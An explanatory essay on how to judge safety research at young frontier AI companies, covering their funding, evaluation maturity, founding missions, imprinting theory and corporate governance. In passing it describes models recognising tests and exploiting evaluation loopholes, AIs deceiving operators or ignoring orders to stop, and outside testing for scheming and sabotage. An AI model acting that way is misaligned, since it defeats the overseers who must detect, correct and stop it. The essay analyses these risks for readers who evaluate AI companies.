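# Safety Research at Young Frontier AI Companies: How to Judge Its Maturity and the Influence of Founding Missions

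## Young frontier companies and what their safety research consists of

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Until recently a few organizations, chiefly Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, built nearly all of them, but since 2023 investors have put tens of billions of dollars into newcomers. A young frontier company is one founded in 2023 or later that builds frontier models or says it intends to. Many of these companies introduced themselves with a founding mission, a public statement of purpose that often promised their AI would be safe or serve human interests. Whether such a promise means anything depends largely on the company's safety research, meaning its work to find, measure and reduce the ways an AI system could cause serious harm.

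Journalists and investors call the newest companies "neolabs". Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, describes them as companies launched in the past two years, many by veterans of the three older labs, with the stated goal of building superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability). Rosenberg and Kotite, partners at the venture capital firm Radical Ventures, count more than $40 billion raised by researcher-led labs since 2024. The figure comes from investors in this market, but its order of magnitude is consistent with the individual funding rounds.

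The young frontier companies differ widely in their origins and aims. Elon Musk started xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mistral is French, and DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), and Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, runs Thinking Machines Lab. Two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI, which began with autonomous coding agents and turned in 2025 to open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of such models, and nobody can withdraw them once they are released. Humans& wants to build AI that helps people collaborate. David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence is pursuing reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a reward, and Yann LeCun's AMI Labs is pursuing alternatives to language models.

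| Company | Founded | Money raised | Approximate staff | Model released by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | March 2023 | $20 billion in a January 2026 round alone | No firm figure | Yes, the Grok models |
| Mistral | April 2023 | €1.7 billion in a September 2025 round alone | No firm figure | Yes, including Mistral Large 4 |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | No firm figure; the hedge fund High-Flyer backed it from the start | No firm figure | Yes, including V4.1 Flash |
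| Reflection AI | March 2024 | About $4.6 billion | 230 to 320 | Yes, Beam 1.0 (October 2026) |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | About $8 billion | 50 | No |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | $2 billion, plus undisclosed sums | 200 (July 2026) | Yes, Inkling (July 2026) and Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) |
| Humans& | Late 2025 | $480 million | No firm figure | None known |
| Ineffable Intelligence | November 2025 | $1.1 billion | No firm figure | No |
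| AMI Labs | Late 2025 | About $1 billion | No firm figure | None known |

Several of these numbers are uncertain. Most of the funding figures for the newer companies come from *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, an analysis by the forecasting firm FutureSearch, and the Humans& figure comes from a blog, Low (2026). SSI's $8 billion includes $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, but Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, points out that neither company disclosed that sum. Other profiles of SSI give $3 billion, $6 billion or $7 billion, and FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* flags one total of $14.1 billion as a fabrication. The staff range for Reflection comes from two different FutureSearch counts. The headcount for Thinking Machines comes from *Thinking Machines Lab*, a page on the jobs site Simplify, which also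 lists $7 billion in funding that FutureSearch's account doesn't support. Since outsiders disagree even about total headcount, they are unlikely to know how many employees work on safety.

### Most of them are not at the frontier

"Frontier company" describes a company's ambition rather than its models' current rank. According to FutureSearch, Anthropic and OpenAI models hold the top five places on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into a single score. The fifth-place model scores 54. Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 30, and Thinking Machines Lab's first Inkling scores about 25 on the current version of the index. The lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports 31 for the newer model. xAI has come closer than most, but according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, its Grok 4.5 did not appear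 generally as capable as the leading models of the time.

FutureSearch also forecast when some of these companies will first have a frontier model. It counted a model as frontier if it ranked in the top five on a recognized index or, for a lab that releases nothing, if reporting and independent experts credibly placed it in that class. The median dates are April 2031 for SSI, October 2031 for Reflection, January 2032 for Thinking Machines, October 2036 for Ineffable and June 2039 for AMI. The ranges are very wide (SSI's runs from November 2027 to July 2039), so the order is more useful than the dates.

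The trailing companies can still do harm. On a test of speeding up low-level programs for graphics chips, Thinking Machines Lab found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63 of 69 tasks on average. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved about 55, Inkling 2 Small about 54, and Mistral Large 4 about 50. The gap looks much narrower here than on the index, though this is only one benchmark, chosen by a company with a model to promote.

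The leading models also keep improving, while the amount of help a person needs to build a weapon stays roughly the same. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cites OpenAI's finding that its "deep research" system, released in early 2025, was "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. That finding describes the system before OpenAI added safeguards. Even a company that trails the leaders by a year or more in late 2026 may well have passed that point.

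### Why outsiders struggle to judge the safety work

Part of the difficulty affects every developer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, warns that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A company could therefore miss a dangerous ability even if it looked for it in good faith. Models also change faster than evidence about their risks emerges.

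Young companies are also harder to judge because few have published a safety framework, which is where an outside judge usually starts. A safety framework is a company's written policy on which severe risks it tests for, what results trigger action, and who decides. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, and they included only one of the nine companies in the table, xAI. The lack of a framework means less for Humans&, Ineffable and AMI, which were weeks or months old at the time, than for Mistral and DeepSeek, which had been releasing models for two years.

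The law fills only part of the gap. Bengio and colleagues note that most risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements. California's Senate Bill 53 requires "large" frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework. FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and $50B Round* puts that company's revenue at a rate of just over $100 million a year, and SSI has no revenue.

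Then there is the word "safety" itself. Two companies can each claim to take it seriously and have almost no work in common.

### Three kinds of safety work

Alignment researchers try to make an AI system do what its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. Training rewards the behavior a trainer can observe, so a system might learn the intended goal or might learn to look good when observed, and the two can be hard to tell apart from outside. The worst outcome is loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. Researchers develop training methods, tools for inspecting what happens inside a model, and ways to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors. They can do much of this on small models or on other companies' open models, so a company can start the work in its first week, long before it has a product.

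Dangerous-capability evaluation has the narrower aim of finding out whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, or cause it on its own. The company first describes a plausible route to disaster, known as a threat model. METR finds that the most common ones involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The company then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must add safeguards or halt. Next, testers measure the model against that threshold. They must work hard to draw out the most the model can do, a process called elicitation, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. They often use a helpful-only variant, a version trained to comply with harmful requests, so that refusals don't hide ability.

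Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as METR summarizes them, are an example of the measuring step. Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, checked how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. A company needs biologists and a reasonably capable model of its own to learn much from such tests.

Everyday product safety deals with harm from ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues list scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery among the documented misuses, though nobody has good data on how common they are. Companies use tools familiar from other internet businesses, such as filters on inputs and outputs, account bans, protections for minors, and a team that reads complaints. They also train models to refuse harmful requests. Companies get feedback quickly because failures lead to angry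 customers and lawsuits within days or months.

Strength in one of these areas carries over poorly to the others. A model that refuses every question about pathogens looks excellent on product safety, but its refusals don't show what it could do for a user who got around them, which is what capability evaluations are meant to measure. And a model with no useful knowledge of biology could still deceive its operators.

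Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, has a serious but lopsided safety program. (It dates from 2019, so it isn't a young company in the sense above.) Its published framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, all real problems for its customers, but METR found no capability thresholds in it and no conditions for halting development or deployment. SSI has no users, so it has hardly any everyday product safety work to do. Since it has published no papers, outsiders can't tell whether its alignment program is outstanding or poor.

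A company's business model also affects what its safety research needs to cover. Thinking Machines Lab first offered Inkling 2 Small only through Tinker, its customization service, and planned to publish the weights after outside testers had finished their safety checks. That order makes sense because staff can watch for abuse and cut off accounts while the model runs on the company's own service. Once the weights are public, those tools stop working, and anyone with modest skill can train the refusals away. A company that publishes weights therefore depends much more on knowing what its model can do before releasing it.

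Companies also have different incentives for each kind of safety research. Customers pay for everyday product safety. Alignment research attracts scientists and sometimes yields methods that make models more useful. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons does little for sales, and its most important possible result is a reason to delay a launch. It is therefore probably the easiest of the three for a young company to skip.

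### Process maturity

A new company has too few results to show how well it does each kind of work, but an observer can look at process maturity. A practice is mature to the extent that it is repeatable, written down, measured and corrected, instead of depending on who happens to do it.

Software engineering has a standard scale for judging an organization's maturity, the Capability Maturity Model. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed it from the late 1980s to help the US Department of Defense judge which contractors could be trusted to deliver software. It has five levels, and each includes the requirements of those below it. Here is what each level would look like for one practice, testing whether a model helps with biological weapons.

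1. Initial. A few days before launch, an engineer who studied biology asks the model some worrying questions and decides that the answers look fine. She keeps no record. If she leaves, the next model may get no test at all.
2. Repeatable. The team saves the questions and the scoring rules, reserves time for the test in the launch schedule, and runs it again on the next model. Staff can now compare results, but another team in the same company might test quite differently.
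3. Defined. One written procedure covers the whole company. It names the threat, the threshold, the amount of elicitation, the timing and the person who decides. OpenAI's "High" threshold has the necessary precision: a model crosses it by giving people with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat.
4. Managed. The company measures the test as well as the model. It knows how often two graders disagree, how experts score on the same questions, and how much a model's score rises when testers put in another week of elicitation.
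5. Optimizing. Errors change the procedure. When testers discover that a model can recognize the test, they redesign it, check that the new version works better, and look again at earlier results that the flaw may have distorted.

The step from the third level to the fourth is easy to underrate. Suppose 20 novices attempt a laboratory planning task with the model and 20 others attempt it with only a search engine, and 40 percent of the first group succeed against 20 percent of the second. With groups this small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about minus 8 to plus 48 percentage points, so the result is compatible with the model giving no help or a great deal. A company at the third level would file the result as the procedure requires, while staff at a fourth-level company would know that the trial was too small to rule out substantial help from the model.

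Publishing a document does not by itself put a company at the third level. xAI's framework, in the version METR examined, describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", and METR did not list xAI among the companies that commit to full elicitation or to a schedule of evaluations. Because these procedures are optional and have no fixed schedule, they are closer to a plan.

Smaller companies deserve some allowance, because the maturity model was written with large defense contractors in mind, and 50 people in two offices can coordinate without much paperwork. Almost any company starts at the first level, so its score has to take into account whether its testing matures before its models become dangerous.

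A more serious limit of the scale is that a mature process can still aim at the wrong danger. The Capability Maturity Model rates how an organization works, not whether it picked the right problem. The frameworks METR compared differed a good deal in the risks they covered. Meta's covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's also covered manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. Meta could have brought its testing to the model's fifth level and still had no threshold for loss of control.

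The mismatch could be worse at companies that reject the usual way of building AI. Developers designed most of today's tests for language models trained on human text. Silver calls human data a fossil fuel and wants Ineffable's systems to learn from their own experience. Such a system might easily pass a question-and-answer test on pathogens because it knows almost nothing about the published research. The more plausible danger is that it pursues its reward in ways its operators never intended, and this could go untested. At such a company, the list of dangers deserves scrutiny before the quality of the tests.

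## Which dangers a founding mission puts first

A company's founding mission is usually the earliest clue to which dangers it puts first. Founders write missions to attract staff and money, so a mission is a poor substitute for a research plan. But different missions can fail in different ways, and founders are likely to worry most about the failure that would make their project pointless. Readers can use four questions to identify that failure and notice what the founders overlooked.

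1. Whom is the AI supposed to serve? It might be a paying customer, all of humanity or nobody in particular. If it is the customer, ask what happens when the customer wants to hurt someone else.
2. Which failure would defeat the purpose? Suppose the company builds exactly the technology it hopes for and the founders are still horrified by the result. What went wrong?
3. Which danger goes unmentioned? Compare the mission with a standard list: loss of control, help with weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and the everyday harms of a consumer product.
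4. What research should follow? Write down the work that would address both the feared failure and the neglected danger, then look for it in what the company publishes.

Reflection AI presents openness as a way to ensure that the power of superintelligence "is not captured by a few". It wants to serve society at large and anyone who builds on its models, so its purpose would fail if a handful of companies owned the strongest AI. The neglected danger is that one of those builders might misuse a model that nobody can withdraw. A reader should therefore look for tests of how dangerous Reflection's models become once someone has trained away their refusals.

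The argument that openness leads to shared power is also weak. Anyone can download the weights, but a company with 100,000 chips can do far more with them than a student with one. Open release probably makes power less concentrated, but it can't "ensure" that a few won't capture it.

The table gives answers for eight companies. Most are based on how the company first described itself, but the answer for Thinking Machines Lab uses its 2026 wording, and the answer for Reflection uses the open-model mission it adopted well after its founding.

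| Company | Whom the AI should serve | Failure that would defeat the purpose | Danger left out or barely mentioned | Research to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Not stated | A superintelligence escapes control | Misuse by whoever commands it | Alignment, and a way to measure it |
| Anthropic (2021) | People in general | Nobody can predict or steer the system | Users who steer it toward harm | Interpretability, training methods, misuse tests |
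| OpenAI (2015) | Humanity as a whole | Private interests capture the benefits | Misuse of widely shared AI | Alignment, rules for what to release |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Each user and organization | A few labs choose everyone's values | Misuse by the user | Human oversight, tests of customized models |
| Reflection AI | Society and developers | A few companies own the strongest AI | Misuse after release | Tests of modified models |
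| Humans& | People working together | AI isolates or manipulates people | Groups with harmful aims | Studies of manipulation and dependence |
| xAI | Nobody directly | The AI deceives itself or others | Misuse, and loss of human control | Honesty, inspection of a model's reasoning |
| AMI Labs | Not stated | Machines still can't plan in the physical world | Extreme risks from machines that can | Limits that hold against a capable planner |

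### Preventing a loss of control

Safe Superintelligence launched in 2024 with "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence. Sutskever said that by "safe" he meant "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to the "trust and safety" teams that moderate content at internet companies. In the previous section's terms, he put alignment first and set everyday product safety aside.

The nuclear comparison is narrower than it looks, because nuclear engineers use "safety" to mean preventing accidents. They treat protection against theft and sabotage as a separate field, security, and checking whether material has been diverted to weapons as a third. A reactor can be safe in this sense while its owner makes plutonium for bombs. Similarly, a superintelligence that obeyed every order would satisfy Sutskever's definition but could still be catastrophic if the wrong people gave the orders. SSI's founding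 statement doesn't identify who would give them, and GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?* points out that Sutskever hadn't explained exactly what he wanted the system to do.

SSI also plans to raise capabilities as fast as possible while safety "always remains ahead". Checking this would require measuring both on a common scale. Researchers have many tests of what a model can do, but no accepted measure of how safe it is, let alone one in the same units. Without a checkable rule, nobody could show that safety had fallen behind. One such rule might be that SSI won't train a stronger model until its monitoring catches 95 percent of the misbehavior that testers plant in the current one.

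SSI's argument is strongest on commercial pressure, because a company with no product to ship can stop for six months if its alignment work is going badly. But it also gets no evidence from users. GZERO Media asks whether a system would still count as safe if it perpetuated racial bias, invented answers or deceived people. Bias and invented answers are mostly product problems, which SSI can reasonably postpone. Deception is harder to postpone, because a system that deceives its users may also deceive its operators. Other companies can look for early signs of deception in millions of conversations, but SSI has to produce them by experiment.

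Anthropic started from a similar fear. When it announced its founding in 2021, it called itself an AI safety and research company and said it would build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" systems. Researchers can study all three properties in models they already have, so staff could begin work on the mission right away. The mission gave less guidance about misuse, since a terrorist could also steer a steerable system. Anthropic later tested whether its models help novices acquire pathogens, a danger that this short description didn't mention.

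### Spreading power

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders wanted to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to make a financial return, and wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills". They feared that a private interest would capture the technology and its benefits. *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) describes OpenAI's mission as putting AI "in the hands of as many people as possible".

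Access was one of the original themes, so this is partly continuity. But giving people a technology and making sure it benefits them are different goals, and a company can measure the first by counting users. The 2025 sentence also comes from an announcement of open-weight models, where emphasizing access made sense. Even so, OpenAI's case suggests that broad missions have a weakness, because later leaders can choose the part that fits their business and still claim to be faithful to the founders.

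Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab has adopted almost the same phrase about human wills. Its stated aim has put the user in charge since its launch in 2025, when it wanted everyone to be able to make AI "serve their unique needs", according to *Thinking Machines*, a page by its investor Lightspeed. By July 2026, the company's *The Future Worth Building Is Human* described the aim as AI that "extends human will and judgment".

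Thinking Machines gives two reasons to fear central control of AI. A lab that trains one model for everyone also chooses that model's values for everyone, so anyone who takes over the lab gains that influence. And if AI does most valuable work without human help, governments and corporations lose a practical reason to care what people need. The company therefore wants organizations to train their own values into a model's weights. It expects alignment to come from many AIs that differ, compete and learn from one another.

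Serving each user's will does not address misuse by that user. A model that extends the will of someone planning a cyberattack is working as intended. Thinking Machines offers no rule for cases in which wills conflict, though it could reply that the victims' wills also count, and it does write that some decisions belong to humanity as a whole. The obvious rule would be for the developer to build in refusals that apply to everyone, which looks a lot like the central control the company objects to. The company acknowledges the problem briefly, citing the mathematician John von Neumann's 1955 warning that nobody can cleanly separate the useful side of technology from the harmful side.

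Having many different models reduces some risks. If every hospital and bank relies on one model with a hidden flaw, they may all fail at once. Variety helps much less against a disaster that one person can cause alone, and wide access makes such a disaster more likely. Suppose 100,000 people customize a powerful model and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is almost 10 percent.

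Thinking Machines deals with misuse more directly in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* than in its mission. It acknowledges there that bad actors can use published weights and that releasing weights indiscriminately would not be safe. A reader who read only the mission would underrate the company's safety thinking.

Humans& wants AI to help people collaborate. The product would defeat that purpose if it isolated its users or quietly steered a group's decisions, so the mission should lead the company to research manipulation and dependence. Again, the mission does not point to misuse, although a tool that helps groups work better together will also help criminal gangs unless someone designs it not to.

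### Trusting curiosity

xAI's original goal was "to understand the true nature of the universe", according to Dezeen's *Elon Musk launches xAI startup "to understand reality"*. The sentence contains no user and nobody to protect, so the link to safety had to come from Musk. He first made it in April 2023, when he was calling the planned system TruthGPT. As The Decoder (2023) recounts, he argued that an AI interested in the universe would be unlikely to destroy humanity, just as humans have chosen not to exterminate chimpanzees. In July he predicted that "a maximally curious AI" would be "pro-humanity" because, in words that Fortune (2023) quotes, "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity."

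Laid out in steps, the argument is as follows.

1. Developers can train an AI to seek understanding of the universe above all else.
2. Such an AI will find a universe with humans more interesting than one without them.
3. It will therefore keep humans in existence.
4. Humans will be well off in the future it creates.

The last step is the weakest, because an AI that is curious about humans has a reason to observe them but, unless it also cares about them, no reason to mind their suffering. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) compares humans to fruit flies, which seldom benefit from scientists' interest in them. A curious AI might make half of humanity miserable to compare them with the happy half. It might dissect a few thousand people and run simulations instead of keeping the rest. Or it might study human happiness until it had learned all it could, then move on.

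Musk's example supports his critics here. Scientists experimented on captive chimpanzees for decades because they wanted knowledge, while the people who campaigned for reserves and an end to the experiments cared about the animals.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged the second step when he interviewed Musk in February 2026. Musk said that Earth is more interesting than Mars, which is mostly rocks. Patel replied that rocks are the wrong comparison, since a superintelligence could turn the same atoms into something more interesting than either. Musk answered that extra copies of the same robot would add little, while eliminating humanity would destroy information. His answer is a fair objection to a planet of identical robots, but it doesn't rule out a more varied replacement. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone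 Dies* (a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence), adds that happy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

Even the first step assumes a solution to the alignment problem. As Astral Codex Ten points out, many different goals would produce curious-looking behavior during training. A system that had learned to seek complexity, for example, could eventually prefer random noise to people. Patel raised a similar worry about a future AI that designs a rocket engine and misleads its operators about how it did so. Musk replied that "Reality is the best verifier", because physics exposes a design that doesn't work. But testing whether the engine works wouldn't show whether the AI had lied about the design process.

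Patel also mentioned physicists who made real discoveries while serving Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union. Musk objected that people trapped in a system don't necessarily believe in it. Patel's examples still show that accurate knowledge of nature can be put to terrible use.

Parts of Musk's case are reasonable. He warned that programming an AI to say things it doesn't believe could make it "go insane and do terrible things". Honesty is a sensible research target whether or not he is right about that. He conceded that "these things are only probabilities". He also thinks that humans can't control something vastly more intelligent than they are, which makes it reasonable to look for a goal that would turn out well without control. Astral Codex Ten answers that an AI that follows orders can try being curious and stop when told to, whereas an AI built to be curious above all else may ignore the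 order to stop. Musk thus accepts loss of control, which SSI and Anthropic set out to prevent, as nearly inevitable.

The most useful research that Musk described would help whether or not he is right that curiosity makes an AI kind. He told Patel that xAI was working on "debuggers" that would trace a mistake or an attempt at deception to its origin inside the model, and he praised Anthropic's work on the same problem. These tools would do little about users who want Grok's help with a crime, a danger that doesn't come up in the truth-seeking argument.

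### Doubting that the danger is near

Some founders doubt that extreme risks are close. Yann LeCun, who announced AMI Labs in late 2025, has argued for years that warnings about AI wiping out humanity are premature. Much of his case is that language models lack a proper understanding of the physical world and can't plan well. AMI aims to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan.

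If AMI succeeds, it will therefore remove one of its founder's main reasons for not worrying. A reader should ask what the company will do when its systems begin to plan competently, and which test result would change its mind. LeCun has proposed making AI "submissive", meaning that it would pursue only the objectives people give it and stay within built-in limits. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* says his presentation of the idea is notably short on specifics. The research to look for would show that such limits hold when a capable planner would achieve more by getting around them.

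A company whose founders don't expect superintelligence soon may still do excellent work on fraud or the reliability of robots, but it is unlikely to look hard for a danger that its leaders consider remote.

### Why a founding aim might last

A mission matters to safety research only if it still guides the company when that research becomes expensive. Sociologists have a theory of why it might. In his 1965 essay "Social Structure and Organizations", Arthur Stinchcombe observed that organizations founded in the same period tend to be alike and often keep that period's form for decades. He suggested that the original form may still work best, that members acquire interests in it and develop beliefs that justify it, and that weak competition may let an outdated form survive. Later researchers called this process imprinting.

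Stinchcombe was explaining why organizations of the same age look alike, so his theory is of limited help in understanding the influence of founding missions. For companies founded between 2023 and 2025, it predicts shared features, such as famous researchers in charge and enormous funding rounds before any revenue. It doesn't explain why SSI and xAI should differ.

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies came closer to testing the influence of individual founders. In *The Road Taken* (1996), Baron, Burton and Hannan report that they identified 676 technology companies in Silicon Valley that were at most ten years old and had at least ten employees. They approached 250 of these and persuaded 100 to take part in 1994. More companies joined later. Interviewers asked a founder of each company whether he or she had an organizational model in mind at the start, and asked the current chief executive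 the same question about the present.

The researchers sorted the answers by what was meant to keep employees at the company (love of the place, interesting work or money), how managers would choose them, and how the company would coordinate their work. Five combinations were common enough to name. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* gives their shares among 167 companies:

- Engineering (31 percent): challenging work, hiring for specific skills, and control by peers.
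- Star (8 percent): challenging work, hiring for long-term potential, and a lot of autonomy.
- Commitment (7 percent): emotional bonds, hiring for cultural fit, and control by peers.
- Bureaucracy (5 percent): challenging work, hiring for specific skills, and formal procedures.
- Autocracy (3 percent): money, hiring for specific skills, and close personal oversight.

The remaining companies fitted none of the five exactly.

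Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, compared founders' and chief executives' answers at 156 companies. The answers fell into the same category at 94 companies (60 percent). That figure overstates the support for the theory, because 48 of the 94 matched only in belonging to the leftover category. Of the 86 young companies whose founders had one of the five named models, 46 (53 percent) still had it.

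Among the 154 companies in the survival analysis, those that had changed the founder's employment model had about three times the failure risk of those that hadn't, after adjustment for industry, revenue and other factors. Hiring an outsider as chief executive had no appreciable effect on that risk. There were only 28 failures, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

It is also unclear how much of the extra risk the change itself caused. Companies in financial trouble may change how they manage people and then fail because of the trouble. Rigoglioso (2007), summarizing the work for Stanford's business school, reports that some companies imposed tighter controls under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short. The researchers measured the change before they observed the failures, which rules out the simplest form of reverse causation, but the trouble could have begun before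 the change.

Another result supports imprinting more directly. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) notes that a founder's original plan predicted how much management and administration the company had when the researchers visited, while the current chief executive's plan did not. Founders were recalling plans made several years before, and companies that had closed couldn't take part. But if founders had adjusted their memories to fit the present, the current executives' answers should have predicted the present at least as well as the founders' did.

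The project studied employment models, so its results apply to AI missions only by analogy. Hannan and colleagues cite an earlier theory that mission is the hardest part of an organization to change, but they didn't test it. Young AI companies have already provided evidence against a strong version of that theory. Reflection began with coding agents, and outsiders now associate it with a mission it announced about a year and a half after its founding. The October 2025 announcement, which Dataconomy reproduces, called "frontier open intelligence accessible to all" the next phase of the company.

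### Other explanations for a company's research

Even when research matches a mission, the mission may not have caused it, because the founders' beliefs can produce both. M. Diane Burton, one of the Stanford researchers, argues that founders necessarily rely on a mental model of the right way to organize and manage. A founder who already fears loss of control will write about it, hire people who study it and approve their budgets. The written mission could then reflect the founder's beliefs but have little effect of its own on the research.

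Comparing companies that are still run by a founder with those that aren't helps to separate these explanations. In the Stanford data, 64.3 percent of founder-run companies had kept every part of the original employment model, compared with 23.6 percent of those with a non-founder chief executive. Struggling or fast-growing companies may be more likely to replace their founders, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to founders leaving. Still, anyone relying on a mission should find out whether the person who believes in it is still in charge.

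The business model can explain the same research. A company that publishes weights has a practical reason to test what happens when users remove a model's refusals, whatever its founders wrote. At Thinking Machines, the mission and the business coincide almost completely because the company sells customization and believes that customization is good for humanity. It writes that it benefits when customers use their own advantages. Its research on customization is therefore weak evidence of whether it would follow the mission if doing so hurt its business.

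Customers and investors also have influence. AE Studio, a consultancy that wants more safety start-ups, accepts in *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* that entrepreneurs focus on what their investors pay attention to. It also takes seriously the worry that companies with customers will prefer alignment methods that help with today's models but may fail on stronger ones. If customers and investors shape research in this way, work on far-off dangers should shrink as sales grow, even if the mission stays the same. Laws, by contrast, push all companies large enough to be covered toward similar work.

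Research that customers don't pay for and the law doesn't require is therefore the most informative about a mission's influence. When such research addresses the danger at the center of the mission, the mission or the founder's beliefs probably had some influence on it. Research on a danger that the mission leaves out must have some other cause.

Before releasing Inkling, for example, Thinking Machines had Apollo Research, an outside safety organization, test the model for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. The company's mission doesn't mention these loss-of-control behaviors, but one could still derive the tests from it, since an AI that sabotages its operators doesn't extend their will. It is harder to derive the tests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, because they are meant to stop a model from doing what some users want.

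Professional habit is a likelier explanation than regulation or customer demand. Apollo had tested OpenAI's o1-preview before its release in September 2024, when Murati was still OpenAI's chief technology officer. California's requirement to publish a safety framework doesn't apply to a company with so little revenue, and few customers choose a model because someone has tested it for scheming. If habit is the reason, this is much like the imprinting Stinchcombe described, in which a new company adopts the practices common in its field when it began. Some of a young company's safety research may then be easier to predict from its founders' previous employers than from its mission.

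## What holds a company to its mission

Founders who believe in a mission don't need rules to make them follow it, but rules matter later, when following it has become expensive or someone else is in charge. The first place to check whether the mission would still bind the company then is its certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates a company and sets out the powers of its owners and directors. The mission on a company's website is weaker evidence because the company can rewrite it in an afternoon.

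Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, and anyone can get their certificates of incorporation from the state. Willison (2026) compared several Anthropic certificates that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained this way. In 2021 Anthropic's legal purpose was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions changed this to "for the long term benefit of humanity". Nonprofits also describe their missions in public tax returns, and a company that wants to list its shares must explain its governance in a filing with the securities regulator.

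Once you have the text, it helps to know who can enforce it in court, who can change it, and who appoints the directors. The power to appoint usually matters most, because directors can replace a chief executive in a day, while a lawsuit can take years.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a public purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance that purpose, the shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, but it doesn't set their relative weights. Directors comply if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

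A board could therefore release a model early to beat a competitor, record that it had considered the risks, and very probably comply. It would also comply if it delayed the model for six months. The freedom to delay is the main benefit of the form, since directors of an ordinary company would have to justify the delay as eventually good for shareholders.

Only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance. Together, the plaintiffs must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* cites a Reuters report that valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, which would make 2 percent of the company worth $30 billion. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so investors who together own $2 million in shares can now meet the threshold.

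People harmed by a model can't bring this kind of suit, because the statute gives directors no duty to them. But a shareholder could sue the board for giving safety too much weight. Damages would also be hard to win. If directors have no conflict of interest, failing to balance competing interests doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Delaware companies can also shield directors from paying damages for mere carelessness.

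The reporting rules are also light. A company must tell its shareholders at least every two years how it has promoted its purpose, but it chooses its own measures and doesn't have to publish the report. Delaware also removed its requirement in 2020 that two-thirds of the shares approve dropping the status. By default, the board now proposes the change and a majority of the voting shares must approve it, though a company can require a larger majority in its certificate.

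Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that public benefit corporation status permits directors to weigh public interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public. The status helps directors who already want to prioritize safety but puts little pressure on those who don't.

### OpenAI's nonprofit control

OpenAI began with a stronger arrangement because it was a nonprofit. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and a state attorney general can take it to court if it neglects its charitable purpose. But OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation said it would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable", which left the decision to the board.

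In the Charter it published in April 2018, OpenAI made the more unusual promise to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It made the promise because it feared that the last stage of a race to build AGI would leave no time for safety.

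The Charter provided no outside judge, so OpenAI would have to decide for itself that a rival was safety-conscious, was ahead, and had passed 50 percent odds of building AGI. Its leaders would have a lot to lose by deciding yes. The Charter also left the details to "case-by-case agreements". OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise. It came closest in November 2023, when its board reportedly approached Anthropic about a merger and Anthropic declined, but that approach came out of a leadership crisis rather than a finding that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

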